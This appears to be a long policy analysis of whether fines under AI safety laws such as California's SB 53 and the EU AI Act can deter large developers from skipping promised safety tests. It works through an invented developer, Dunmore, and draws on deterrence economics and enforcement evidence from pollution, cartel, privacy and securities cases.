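| $38 million | $760 million | $380 million | $152 million | $76 million |
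| $96 million | $1.92 billion | $960 million | $384 million | $192 million |

A $1 million fine is large enough only in the top row, and only if Dunmore is caught at least a quarter of the time. Under the same assumptions, each day of early release is worth about $2.7 million to Dunmore, so California's maximum fine can deter a release at most a little over two hours early. A second violation, for the false statement in Dunmore's report, would raise that limit to more than four hours.

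California's maximum fine might have some deterrent effect on a much smaller company. A developer with revenue of $500 million, just below the level at which SB 53's fine applies, would gain about $384,000 from a two-week head start, and a fine of about $1.5 million would deter it. The maximum is therefore roughly the right size for a company at the bottom of the range, particularly if a court finds two violations. It is too small for larger companies because the gain from a head start grows with the company's size, while the maximum stays fixed.

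The EU's limit works much better, but it can temporarily be too low for a fast-growing company because it is based on past revenue. At Anthropic's current revenue rate of $68 billion a year, a two-week head start would be worth about $52 million on these assumptions. Deterring it would take a fine of about $209 million, which is more than the $138 million limit based on the company's 2025 revenue. A limit based on its 2026 revenue would easily be high enough.

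### How often do companies get caught?

No one knows what share of violations by AI developers comes to light, because undiscovered violations can't be counted. Researchers on accounting fraud face the same problem, and one group found a way to estimate the share that is detected.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny than other companies. Suppose fraud normally comes to light at 2% of companies, but came to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, because even the closer scrutiny could have missed some.

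Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of frauds are detected and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, though they count alleged misconduct as fraud. Their August 2014 draft put the share of frauds detected at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. The estimates depend on how researchers define fraud and which companies they compare, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

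Not every detected violation leads to a fine. If a third of violations come to light and three-quarters of those end in a penalty, p is 25%, the figure in Dunmore's case. The true figure for California is probably lower. A listed company has an outside auditor, and shareholders' lawyers look for reasons to sue it, whereas hardly anyone outside Dunmore could have noticed a missing test. By late November 2026, the state had announced no penalties under SB 53. But only a handful of companies face these duties, and journalists watch them closely.

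An average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of false financial accounts, found that the largest 20% of detected misstatements made up 92% of the total amount misstated. If violations of AI safety laws are as uneven, the chance of catching the few worst ones matters more than the chance of catching a typical one. The worst ones could be easier or harder to catch.

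Dunmore's estimate of its chances of being fined matters more than the actual chances. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the probability they perceive, and that they can take time to notice a change in enforcement. A developer that has never seen a competitor pay a fine may treat p as almost zero. California's suit against OpenAI has probably raised every developer's estimate somewhat, and the annual audits in Illinois should raise it further from 2028.

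In theory, a state can make up for a low fine by catching more violators, or for poor detection by raising the fine. Becker noticed that raising the fine is cheaper, because investigators cost money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. But a fixed maximum limits how far the state can raise the fine, and also how much better detection can achieve. Even if California caught every violation (p = 100%), a $1 million fine would deter only violations that gain the developer less than $1 million. More investigators would help the public learn about skipped tests, but they couldn't make the fine large enough to stop Dunmore.

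Lying can be cheaper than confessing. If Dunmore had admitted the skipped test in its transparency report, and the state fined every company that confessed, it would have owed up to $1 million. Lying was a second violation, which raised the possible fine to $2 million. But Dunmore had only a 25% chance of being caught, so its expected fine was at most $500,000. At those odds, honesty would be cheaper only if the fine for the lie were more than three times the fine for skipping the test.

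The alternative is to reduce the fine for a company that reports itself. Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting it just below the fine the company would expect if it stayed silent, which here means just under $500,000. The company then has a reason to confess, and the expected fine for breaking the law barely falls. A California judge could do this by treating a confession as a sign of a less severe violation, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee a lower fine, so Dunmore's lawyers couldn't count on one.

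### Late fines and mistaken ones

A company that breaks the law today may not pay for years, and in the meantime it can invest the money. If it expects a yearly return of r on its investments and pays the fine after t years, the minimum fine becomes:

F ≥ g × (1 + r)^t / p

An ambitious technology company might expect to earn 15% a year on its money. At that rate, the minimum fine needed to deter Dunmore rises from $152 million to $231 million if it pays after three years, and to $404 million if it pays after seven, roughly how long the accounting cases studied by Call and colleagues took. A $1 million fine due in seven years costs Dunmore only about $376,000 in today's money. At a 25% chance of paying, that fine deters only violations that would gain Dunmore less than $94,000. Charging interest from the date of the violation would remove most of this effect. A fine based on turnover just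 before the decision would also grow with the company during the case.

Courts make mistakes as well. A judge who wrongly clears Dunmore lowers p, which the formula already covers. A judge who penalises a developer that kept its promises also weakens deterrence, which is less obvious. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company compares the fine it expects if it breaks the law with the fine it expects if it obeys, and mistaken fines narrow the difference. If q is the chance that an obedient developer pays anyway, the rule becomes:

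F ≥ g / (p − q)

If an honest developer has a 5% chance of being wrongly fined (q), Dunmore's minimum fine rises from $152 million to $190 million. An honest developer would then pay $9.5 million on average in wrongful fines.

This is the best reason not to set enormous fines just to be safe. With a $10 billion fine, the same 5% chance would cost an honest developer $500 million on average, far more than the test is worth to a dishonest one. The honest developer might respond by promising as little as possible in its framework, or by testing so cautiously that useful models came out months late. Clear promises that a court can check would lower q, so the state could set larger fines with less risk to honest companies.

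### When the harm is more than a company can pay

A legislature could make developers pay for any disaster they cause instead of penalising skipped tests. Companies would then have a financial reason to test their models, without the state having to review their paperwork. This works well for ordinary accidents but fails for the largest ones, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

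*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Anthropic had total assets of about $147 billion at the end of June 2026, and Bloomberg reported that it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than either figure, and an engineered virus could do similar damage.

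Suppose the outside test would lower the chance of such a disaster by 1 in 100,000. The public would gain $160 million from the test on average ($16 trillion divided by 100,000). A developer worth $1.4 trillion would gain only $14 million, because the most its owners can lose is the company. The test would cost the developer $38 million in delayed sales, which is much less than the public's gain but more than its own. A developer that weighs only money would therefore skip the test, even if it knew that a court would hold it liable for every death. Raising the penalty for a disaster wouldn't change this, because the developer would already be losing everything.

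Penalising the skipped test avoids the problem. A company with $50 billion in revenue can afford a fine of $152 million, and the state can collect it while the company still exists. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about storing chemicals in a badly built tank. A penalty for using the tank can deter as well as a much larger penalty for a spill, because it applies whether or not the tank leaks.

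They also give reasons to prefer penalties for actual harm. A driver who causes an accident may be easier to catch than one who only speeds, for example. It can also be hard to work out how much danger an act creates. SB 53 partly avoids this difficulty by holding developers to promises they wrote themselves, so the state doesn't have to calculate the danger. But this doesn't cover dangers the developer never promised to test for, so liability for harm is still a useful backstop, at least up to the amount a company can pay.

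Smaller developers reach the limit of what they can pay sooner. A company with revenue of $600 million might be unable to pay for even $1 billion of damage, the lowest amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophic risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring such companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they start a dangerous activity. Insurance makes them more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, but otherwise it makes them less careful. An insurer would therefore need to know whether Dunmore had run its test, which the state also struggles to find out. An asset requirement could also shut out small companies that would have been careful.

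### Companies want other things besides money

So far, Dunmore has cared only about fines and sales. Real developers have other reasons to keep their promises, some of them financial. A business customer might cancel a contract after learning about a skipped test, and investors might sell their shares. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, a 0.01% fall in value would be $140 million, about as much as Dunmore's minimum fine. If a violation reliably had that effect, a small fine might be enough, because the fine would mainly serve to make the violation public.

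But customers and investors can only react to what they find out, so their reaction depends on detection, as a fine does. Their reaction may also encourage violations. An investor in Dunmore doesn't bear most of the harm from a pandemic, and might be more upset about a late release than about a missing test.

Some developers have also tied themselves to aims other than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements could lead Anthropic to run a test that it would skip if it followed the formula. How often this would happen is much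 harder to predict, because a duty to balance interests leaves the directors a lot of freedom. In any case, a fine has to be large enough to deter the developer with the fewest scruples, because that company's shortcuts put pressure on the others.

A small fine can even make behavior worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centers started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping staff waiting, and now felt they were paying for the time. A $1 million fine might have the same effect at Dunmore if managers began to treat it as a launch cost. But technology companies are very different from parents, and a public lawsuit by the state is more shameful than a charge on a day-care bill.

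The formula also treats Dunmore as one person, but a vice-president made the decision. His bonus may depend on the release date, and he will probably have changed jobs by the time a court rules. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right fine will control its own staff, for example by monitoring them and writing better contracts. Dunmore could make bonuses depend on completed tests. It would have a strong reason to do so if a violation cost it $152 million, but little reason if the maximum fine were $1 million.

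Even under a well-designed contract, an employer can take only a limited amount from an employee. If the vice-president expects to make $20 million from his shares after a successful launch, losing a $500,000 bonus won't worry him much. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the threat of prison can be useful when an employee could do more harm than he could ever pay for, even if his employer can afford the fine. SB 53 doesn't threaten prison, so deterring the vice-president depends mostly on how Dunmore would punish him.

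## Have fines changed how large companies behave in other industries?

Fines have reduced violations in industries where regulators see most of what companies do. The best example is water pollution from American paper mills. Fines against the largest technology companies have a weaker record, partly because a company can spend years appealing before it pays.

### Pollution from paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied pulp and paper mills that broke water pollution limits. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since managers who saw another mill fined concluded that theirs could be fined too. They detected no effect from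 non-monetary sanctions.

About 98% of mills already met their legal limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction in violations means a drop from roughly 20 to about 7 per 1,000 monthly readings.

Federal law requires the mills to measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so a regulator can find many violations without visiting. Dunmore, the invented developer, files nothing that would reveal its skipped test. If California fined Dunmore, other developers would learn that the state punishes skipped tests when it finds out about them, but they might still expect it to find out about very few.

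Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to other employers. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. The economist Matthew Johnson (2020) compared the effects of penalties just above and just below the cutoff. Other workplaces complied better after a press release, and he estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. A successful SB 53 case would probably get far more press coverage than a workplace fine, though only a handful of companies would need to notice it.

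Regulators can also add to the penalty for a first violation by watching the offender more closely afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives serious violators a priority status that brings more scrutiny and higher fines. One plant with that status paid double for a minor release, and lost the status only after it had invested twice in pollution control. Vreugdenhil and a co-author studied a Texas scheme in which a violation at one plant leads to tougher enforcement at the owner's other plants. They estimate that this works substantially better than treating each plant separately. If a developer skipped one test, a state could similarly examine all of its models, but SB 53 gives California no routine power to inspect them.

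Researchers disagree about whether it is better to make fines likelier or larger. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, reports that likelihood mattered more in several empirical studies, while size mattered more in laboratory experiments.

### Cartel fines and the overcharge

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to keep prices high. Economists can compare a cartel's fine with its gain by estimating the overcharge, the amount the agreement added to the price. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni (2015) corrected a large set of earlier estimates for bias and put the typical overcharge at about 16%.

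To calculate a cartel fine, the European Commission starts with up to 30% of a company's annual sales of the affected product, multiplied by the number of years the cartel lasted. It then adds up to 25% of one year's sales. Suppose a company sold €116 million of goods a year for five years, including €16 million a year from overcharging. It would have gained about €80 million over the five years, and the starting amount of the fine could reach about €203 million. A fine of that size would deter the company if it expected at least a 39% chance of having to pay. If it expected a 25% chance, the fine would have to be €320 million to deter it.

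Penalties for cartels have often been too low to deter them. In "Cartels as Rational Business Strategy" (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande estimated that American sanctions, including damages paid to customers and prison terms for executives, were only 9% to 21% as large as they should have been. Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier (2011) studied 64 cartels and found that European fines were also generally too low.

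Both studies had to assume a detection probability, and both looked only at cartels that the authorities had caught. Cartels that never formed because their potential members feared a fine are missing from the data. The studies therefore show that penalties were too small to stop the cartels that did form, but not how many others the penalties prevented.

Fines seem to work better when a cartel member can escape them by confessing. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing leniency to the first member that reported a cartel before an investigation started. Nathan Miller (2009) found that cartel discoveries rose at first and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. This policy would be harder to copy for AI safety, because a company that skips a test alone, as Dunmore did, has no partner that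 might confess first.

### Privacy fines that companies haven't paid

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies.

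Ireland has imposed more than half of the total because many of these companies have their European headquarters there. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists about €4.04 billion in fines up to April 2026, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. It had collected only one of its 12 fines of more than €1 million, a €17 million fine on Meta. The other 11 were under appeal, including one imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021. Most of the organisations that had paid were public bodies and smaller businesses.

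| Company | Year of decision | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal |
| Amazon | 2021 | €746 million | Annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok | 2025 | €530 million | Under appeal |
| Meta (Instagram) | 2022 | €405 million | Under appeal |
| Google | 2026 | €403 million | Announced in September 2026; needs a court's confirmation |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 2022 | €390 million | Under appeal |

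Under Irish law, a fine is payable only after a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect it during an appeal. On September 21, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its fine against Google over the company's handling of location data. The next day, the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that the regulator had still collected barely €20 million in fines. If a company earns 15% a year on its money, delaying payment for five years halves the real cost of a fine that accrues no interest.

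Some large fines may never be paid. A Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's record $854 million privacy fine after finding that the regulator had not properly carried out its analysis, and the regulator must now reassess the case (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), the court confirmed most of the violations it examined but ruled that the regulator had skipped two legally required analyses. The annulled fine made up about a tenth of DLA Piper's total.

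Ireland's rule won't delay fines under the AI Act, because the European Commission imposes those itself. When a company appeals against a competition fine, the Commission normally requires it to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If the Commission handles AI fines the same way, a developer would have less to gain from a slow appeal.

Studies of compliance suggest that the GDPR changed behavior only temporarily. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies that received their visitors' data. The websites used 15% fewer of these companies in the week after the law took effect, but the number was back to its old level by the end of 2018. Regulators had not yet imposed a large fine, so websites may have prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't arrive.

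In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. The study has no comparison group of websites not subject to the law, so it measures how common violations were but not whether fines reduced them.

France had more success when it combined a fine with a specific order. In January 2022, its regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook under a related privacy law, because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave each company three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. Google introduced a "reject all" button that spring. The regulator could check compliance by opening the website, but it could not check a biological test inside Dunmore that way.

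### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook's case resembles that of an AI company breaking its safety framework, because Facebook paid a penalty for breaking an earlier commitment. In 2012 it had settled a privacy case by accepting an FTC order that banned it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information.

The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook kept sharing the data of users' friends with app developers, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. Facebook removed a disclosure about the practice from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but the FTC says the sharing continued until at least June 2018. Facebook also allegedly collected phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it used them for advertising.

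In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. According to The National Interest, this was 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and about 23% of its profit. As a share of revenue, it was three times the 3% limit on fines that the EU AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models.

Facebook's share price closed 1.8% higher on the news of its $5 billion privacy settlement, according to Firstpost's *Facebook ordered $5 billion settlement by US regulators over privacy issues*. MIT Technology Review estimated that the rise added about $10 billion to the company's value. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, so investors expected a large penalty and the share price already reflected it. The rise therefore doesn't show that the fine cost Facebook nothing. MIT Technology Review attributed it to investors' relief that the settlement would not affect Facebook's profitable way of collecting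 and sharing data.

People disagreed about whether Facebook's $5 billion fine was large enough. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, arguing that the fine was less than Facebook's potential liability given what the company had gained, and that his colleagues had cited no analysis of those gains. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* took the opposite view. Facebook later told a court that the sum was "orders of magnitude greater" than the FTC could reasonably have won at trial, according to MLex's *Facebook's defense of $5 billion penalty stirs suspicions about FTC settlement* (2020). Facebook had a reason to exaggerate, because it was defending the settlement against groups that wanted it annulled.

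The settlement also imposed a 20-year order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new product, create an independent privacy committee on its board, and work with an outside assessor who did not rely only on management's word. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false certification. The FTC majority defended the settlement as "sweeping".

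In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order. This is only limited evidence that the $5 billion penalty failed, because much of the alleged misconduct was old. The FTC said an app for children had misled parents from late 2017 until mid-2019, and that some developers kept improper access to data until mid-2020, only a few months after the order took effect in April 2020. The assessor also found several gaps in the privacy program, which are a better sign of continuing problems. The FTC would probably not have known about these gaps if the settlement had consisted only of money.

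The agency proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and to bar it from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that it was complying. Meta challenged the agency's power to do this. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) rejected Meta's arguments in January 2024, and an appeals court refused to pause the case in March, according to Claims Journal (2024). Meta still described the proceeding in a quarterly filing from 2025, more than two years after it began.

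Private lawsuits added to the cost. Meta agreed to pay users $725 million in a settlement that became final in May 2025. Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other directors, initially for $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. They claimed that the board had agreed to the FTC's terms partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay under the $190 million settlement. If so, the directors' own money was at much less risk than it first appeared.

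### Can a fine increase violations?

The main evidence that a small fine can act as a price, and so make a violation more common, is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The researchers first counted late parents for four weeks. Six centers then charged parents 10 shekels, under $3 at the time, for each child picked up more than ten minutes late. The fine stayed in place for twelve weeks, while the other four centers charged nothing.

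Late arrivals roughly doubled at the day-care centers that introduced a fine, and did not fall after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini report in the published version. Besides easing parents' guilt, the fine may have shown them that being late would cost 10 shekels at worst. This second effect seems more worrying for AI law, because a company can learn that the maximum fine is $1 million whether or not it feels guilt.

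The experiment was small and tested only one amount, less than 1% of the monthly fee, so it can't show how parents would have responded to a fine of 500 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, note that the original data consisted only of weekly averages for each center, so it is impossible to tell whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few became much worse. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, revisited the question with survey experiments. Surveys give researchers more control over what people know about the fine, but they record what people say they would do rather than what they actually do.

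A study of Norwegian hospitals suggests that organisations can respond to fines as the parents did. Local governments sometimes had to pay a fine when a patient who was ready to leave hospital had to wait for a place in long-term care. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients stayed in hospital longer where the fine applied. But the local governments were public bodies with a duty to patients, so they may be more like the parents than like a technology company.

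The paper mills responded to fines in the opposite way from the day-care parents in Haifa. A fined mill could expect closer attention and larger penalties if it broke the law again, whereas a late parent paid the same 10 shekels every time. SB 53 is more like the day-care fine, because its $1 million maximum doesn't rise for repeat violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum after the first violation but don't raise it further. A developer in any of these states can therefore budget for the maximum fine for each violation when it plans a launch. Unlike the parents, it would still have to worry about public attention and other lawsuits.

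### When reputation costs more than the fine

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The paper estimated that lost reputation cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much, through lower sales and higher costs for contracts and borrowing.

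Researchers divided up the fall in each company's market value after its misconduct came to light, to estimate how much was due to legal penalties and how much to damaged reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, according to the University of Washington. Expected legal penalties explained $0.36 of the extra loss and damaged reputation explained $2.71. The reputation figure is whatever remains after subtracting the other costs, so it will be too high if investors were also reacting to something else, such as the departure of a talented but dishonest chief executive.

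Reputation seems to matter far less when a company harms people it doesn't do business with. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found the same contrast in British financial regulation, where reputational losses were on average nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors.

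This difference makes sense because customers and investors can protect themselves by taking their money elsewhere. If a company falsifies its accounts, lenders will doubt its next accounts and charge it more to borrow. If a paper mill pollutes a river, the people harmed downstream may never have bought anything from it, and its customers still get the same paper at the same price.

Most victims of a catastrophic AI accident would also be strangers to the developer. If Dunmore skips its biological test, its customers get the same model two weeks earlier, and each of them bears only a tiny part of the added risk of a pandemic. As long as nothing goes wrong, they have little reason to leave. Fines therefore have to provide more of the deterrence for catastrophic risk than for accounting fraud.

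A false statement about the test is different because it may make customers doubt Dunmore's other claims. A hospital that learns the company lied about biological safety could reasonably wonder whether it also lied about protecting patients' records. The state might therefore damage Dunmore's reputation more by proving that the company made a false statement than by proving that it skipped the test, even if the fines were the same.

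Facebook's experience suggests that this damage can be brief. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% over the next ten days but had recovered by mid-May. The leak affected users, but most of Facebook's revenue came from advertisers, whose advertisements still reached the same audience.

### A few fast-growing developers

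Frontier developers are growing faster than most of these companies. The $5 billion that Facebook paid equalled about 33 days of its 2018 revenue, but by 2024 the company took in that much in 11 days. Some AI developers are growing much faster than Facebook did, so a fine that is large relative to a developer's revenue at the time of the violation may be small by the time a court confirms it.

There are also too few developers to repeat the study of paper mills. Suppose California watches five developers, each with a 20% chance of breaking its framework in a given year. Even if fines have no effect, there is a 33% chance that none will break its framework that year. If a fine on one developer cuts each developer's risk by two-thirds, that chance rises to 71%. One year without violations after the first fine would therefore be only weak evidence that the fine had worked, even if the state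 could detect every violation.

On the other hand, a fine might influence an industry of five companies faster than one of hundreds of mills. The AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their lawyers will all read the first SB 53 judgment. The judgment would affect them most if it resolved questions they can't answer now, such as how a court counts violations and how much detail it expects in a promise. They would learn much less from a settlement for a round sum with no admission of wrongdoing.

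Researchers could learn more by studying decisions inside the companies, such as whether each developer delayed releases to finish promised tests more often after the first fine than before it. The independent audits in Illinois could supply some of this information from 2028. The published copies may leave out the details, so the state would need to give researchers access to the full reports or publish a count of deviations for each developer.

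## Which kinds of penalty keep their force against a very large company?

A penalty keeps its force against a very large company if it grows with the company, like a fine set as a share of revenue, or if it takes a product off the market. A fixed fine, whether charged once or daily, matters less as revenue rises. Prosecuting executives could work at a company of any size, but regulators have rarely tried it against the heads of large companies.

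Some of the most recent evidence comes from Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. The table compares six penalty designs against a fixed maximum such as California's.

| Design | A law that uses it | What it fixes | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
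| Share of turnover | EU AI Act | The maximum rises with the company's size | Turnover can be a poor guide to what the company gained |
| Penalty for each day | US Clean Water Act | A long violation costs more than a short one | A fixed daily rate matters less as revenue grows |
| Higher penalty for repeats | US Occupational Safety and Health Act | The price of a violation goes up | The first violation stays cheap |
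| Disgorgement | US Securities Exchange Act | The amount follows the profit | A company that often escapes detection still gains |
| Personal liability | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The person who decides has something to lose | Regulators seldom use it against large companies |
| Limits on training or release | EU AI Act | The company loses its head start | Customers may lose a product they need |

### One skipped test, three penalties

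Suppose Dunmore, the invented developer, now has $70 billion in annual revenue, and Pell, a smaller invented one, has $600 million. Each skips an outside test it had promised and hides this for 90 days before the state finds out.

The assumptions about gain and detection are the same as those used earlier for Dunmore. Skipping the test brings the release forward by two weeks, which is worth 2% of two weeks' revenue, and the company expects a 25% chance of being fined. The court counts one violation and imposes the maximum fine.

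Dunmore gains about $54 million. Dividing that by 0.25 gives a minimum fine of about $215 million. Pell gains about $460,000, so a fine of about $1.8 million would deter it.

| Penalty | Dunmore ($70 billion) | Pell ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $1 million maximum | $1 million, or 0.5% of the fine needed | $1 million, or 54% of the fine needed |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million, or 42% of the fine needed | $90 million, or 49 times the fine needed |
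| 3% of turnover | $2.1 billion, or 9.8 times the fine needed | $18 million, or 9.8 times the fine needed |

The fixed fine is too small for both companies. The daily fine would take about seven months to become large enough for Dunmore, but 90 days of it would cost Pell 15% of its annual revenue for a violation worth less than half a million dollars.

The 3% limit is the same multiple of the necessary fine for both companies because the example assumes that a head start is worth the same share of revenue to each. That assumption may overstate Dunmore's gain or understate Pell's, which might be far larger if an early release attracted investors. But the limit leaves plenty of room for error, since it could deter either company from this violation even if the chance of a fine were only about 2.6%.

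### Turnover, days and repeat violations

The Online Safety Act sets a higher maximum penalty than the AI Act's 3%. The limit is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*.

"Qualifying" revenue means revenue connected with the services the act regulates. This restriction addresses a problem that also arises in AI law. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a penalty of 3% of its total turnover could be enormous compared with anything it gained by skipping a test on one model. For a start-up, a penalty based on turnover can be too small. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, would have owed nothing under such a penalty when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, because it had not yet sold a product.

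Measuring revenue takes work, but a regulator can do it in advance. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, explains that the same definition of revenue is used for both its fees and the maximum penalty. Ofcom can also estimate the figure when a company fails to supply it. An American state could do something similar if it charged developers an annual fee based on revenue.

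Some daily penalties punish a company for the days it has already spent breaking the law. The Clean Water Act, which covers the paper mills discussed earlier, allows more than $68,000 per day for each violation. Other daily penalties put pressure on a company until it complies. In its 4chan decision, Ofcom set short deadlines backed by daily penalties (RPC, *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*, 2026).

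Both give Dunmore a reason to stop. A single fixed fine doesn't, because once Dunmore has released an untested model, the fine is the same whether it runs the test the next day or never. The proposed federal penalty of $1 million a day is too low for Dunmore, which takes in about $192 million a day. The EU's Digital Services Act solves this problem by allowing penalties of up to 5% of a platform's average daily turnover for each day it defies certain decisions. That would be about $9.6 million a day for Dunmore and about $82,000 for Pell.

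Higher penalties for repeat violations make it harder for a company to treat the fine as a routine cost. American workplace safety law allows roughly ten times as much for a repeated violation as for an ordinary serious one. New York and Illinois triple their $1 million maximum only once, after the first violation. Even if they tripled it after every violation, it wouldn't reach $215 million until Dunmore's sixth. A higher rate for repeats seems useful in addition to a large first fine, but it can't replace one, because a first violation could cause a disaster.

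### Taking back the profit

Disgorgement, which California is seeking from OpenAI, has no fixed ceiling. If the court can work out what the company gained, the company pays that amount.

On its own, though, disgorgement is too weak whenever a company might escape detection. Dunmore gains $54 million and has a 25% chance of having to give it back, so it expects to lose about $13 million and keep about $40 million. A court would have to add a fine of about $161 million to make the violation unprofitable.

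The gain is also hard to prove. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that disgorgement in securities cases should generally not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits. A developer that loses billions of dollars a year could argue that it made no profit from an early release, even if the release won it customers and raised the company's value. A court could reject that argument by counting only the extra income and costs from those two weeks, but the experts on each side would probably disagree about both.

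The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies give up the technology as well. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms developed with users' photos. This penalty suits a company that built its model unlawfully. Dunmore's model is lawful apart from the missing test, so making the company destroy it would be excessive if it later passed the test.

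### Making executives answer for the decision

Shareholders bear a company's fine, even when a manager made the decision that led to it. If the vice-president who skipped Dunmore's test owns 0.001% of its shares, his part of a $2.1 billion fine is about $21,000. He might easily earn more than that from a successful launch. Dunmore could punish him itself, but its directors may be unwilling to if they also wanted the early release.

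The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they state that they have reviewed the report and know of no material falsehood in it. Section 906 makes a knowingly false certification a crime, with up to 20 years in prison if it is wilful.

An AI law could require Dunmore's chief executive to certify that the company had completed every promised test. She would have a strong reason to ask for the laboratory's report, and the vice-president would have to either tell her the truth or deceive her. Certification would make it harder for senior managers to avoid learning about a missing test, though it wouldn't improve the tests themselves.

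Enforcement has been disappointing. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of more than two decades of enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that the overwhelming majority of section 302 actions named executives of smaller listed companies. Almost none were against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The agency has mostly used false certification as an extra claim in cases about other misconduct. The rule may still have made some executives more careful, which a count of cases can't measure.

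Criminal charges can be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted their part in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought the government had wrongly assumed it was certain to win. Jurors had to decide what Scrushy personally knew, and a jury in Dunmore's case would face the same question.

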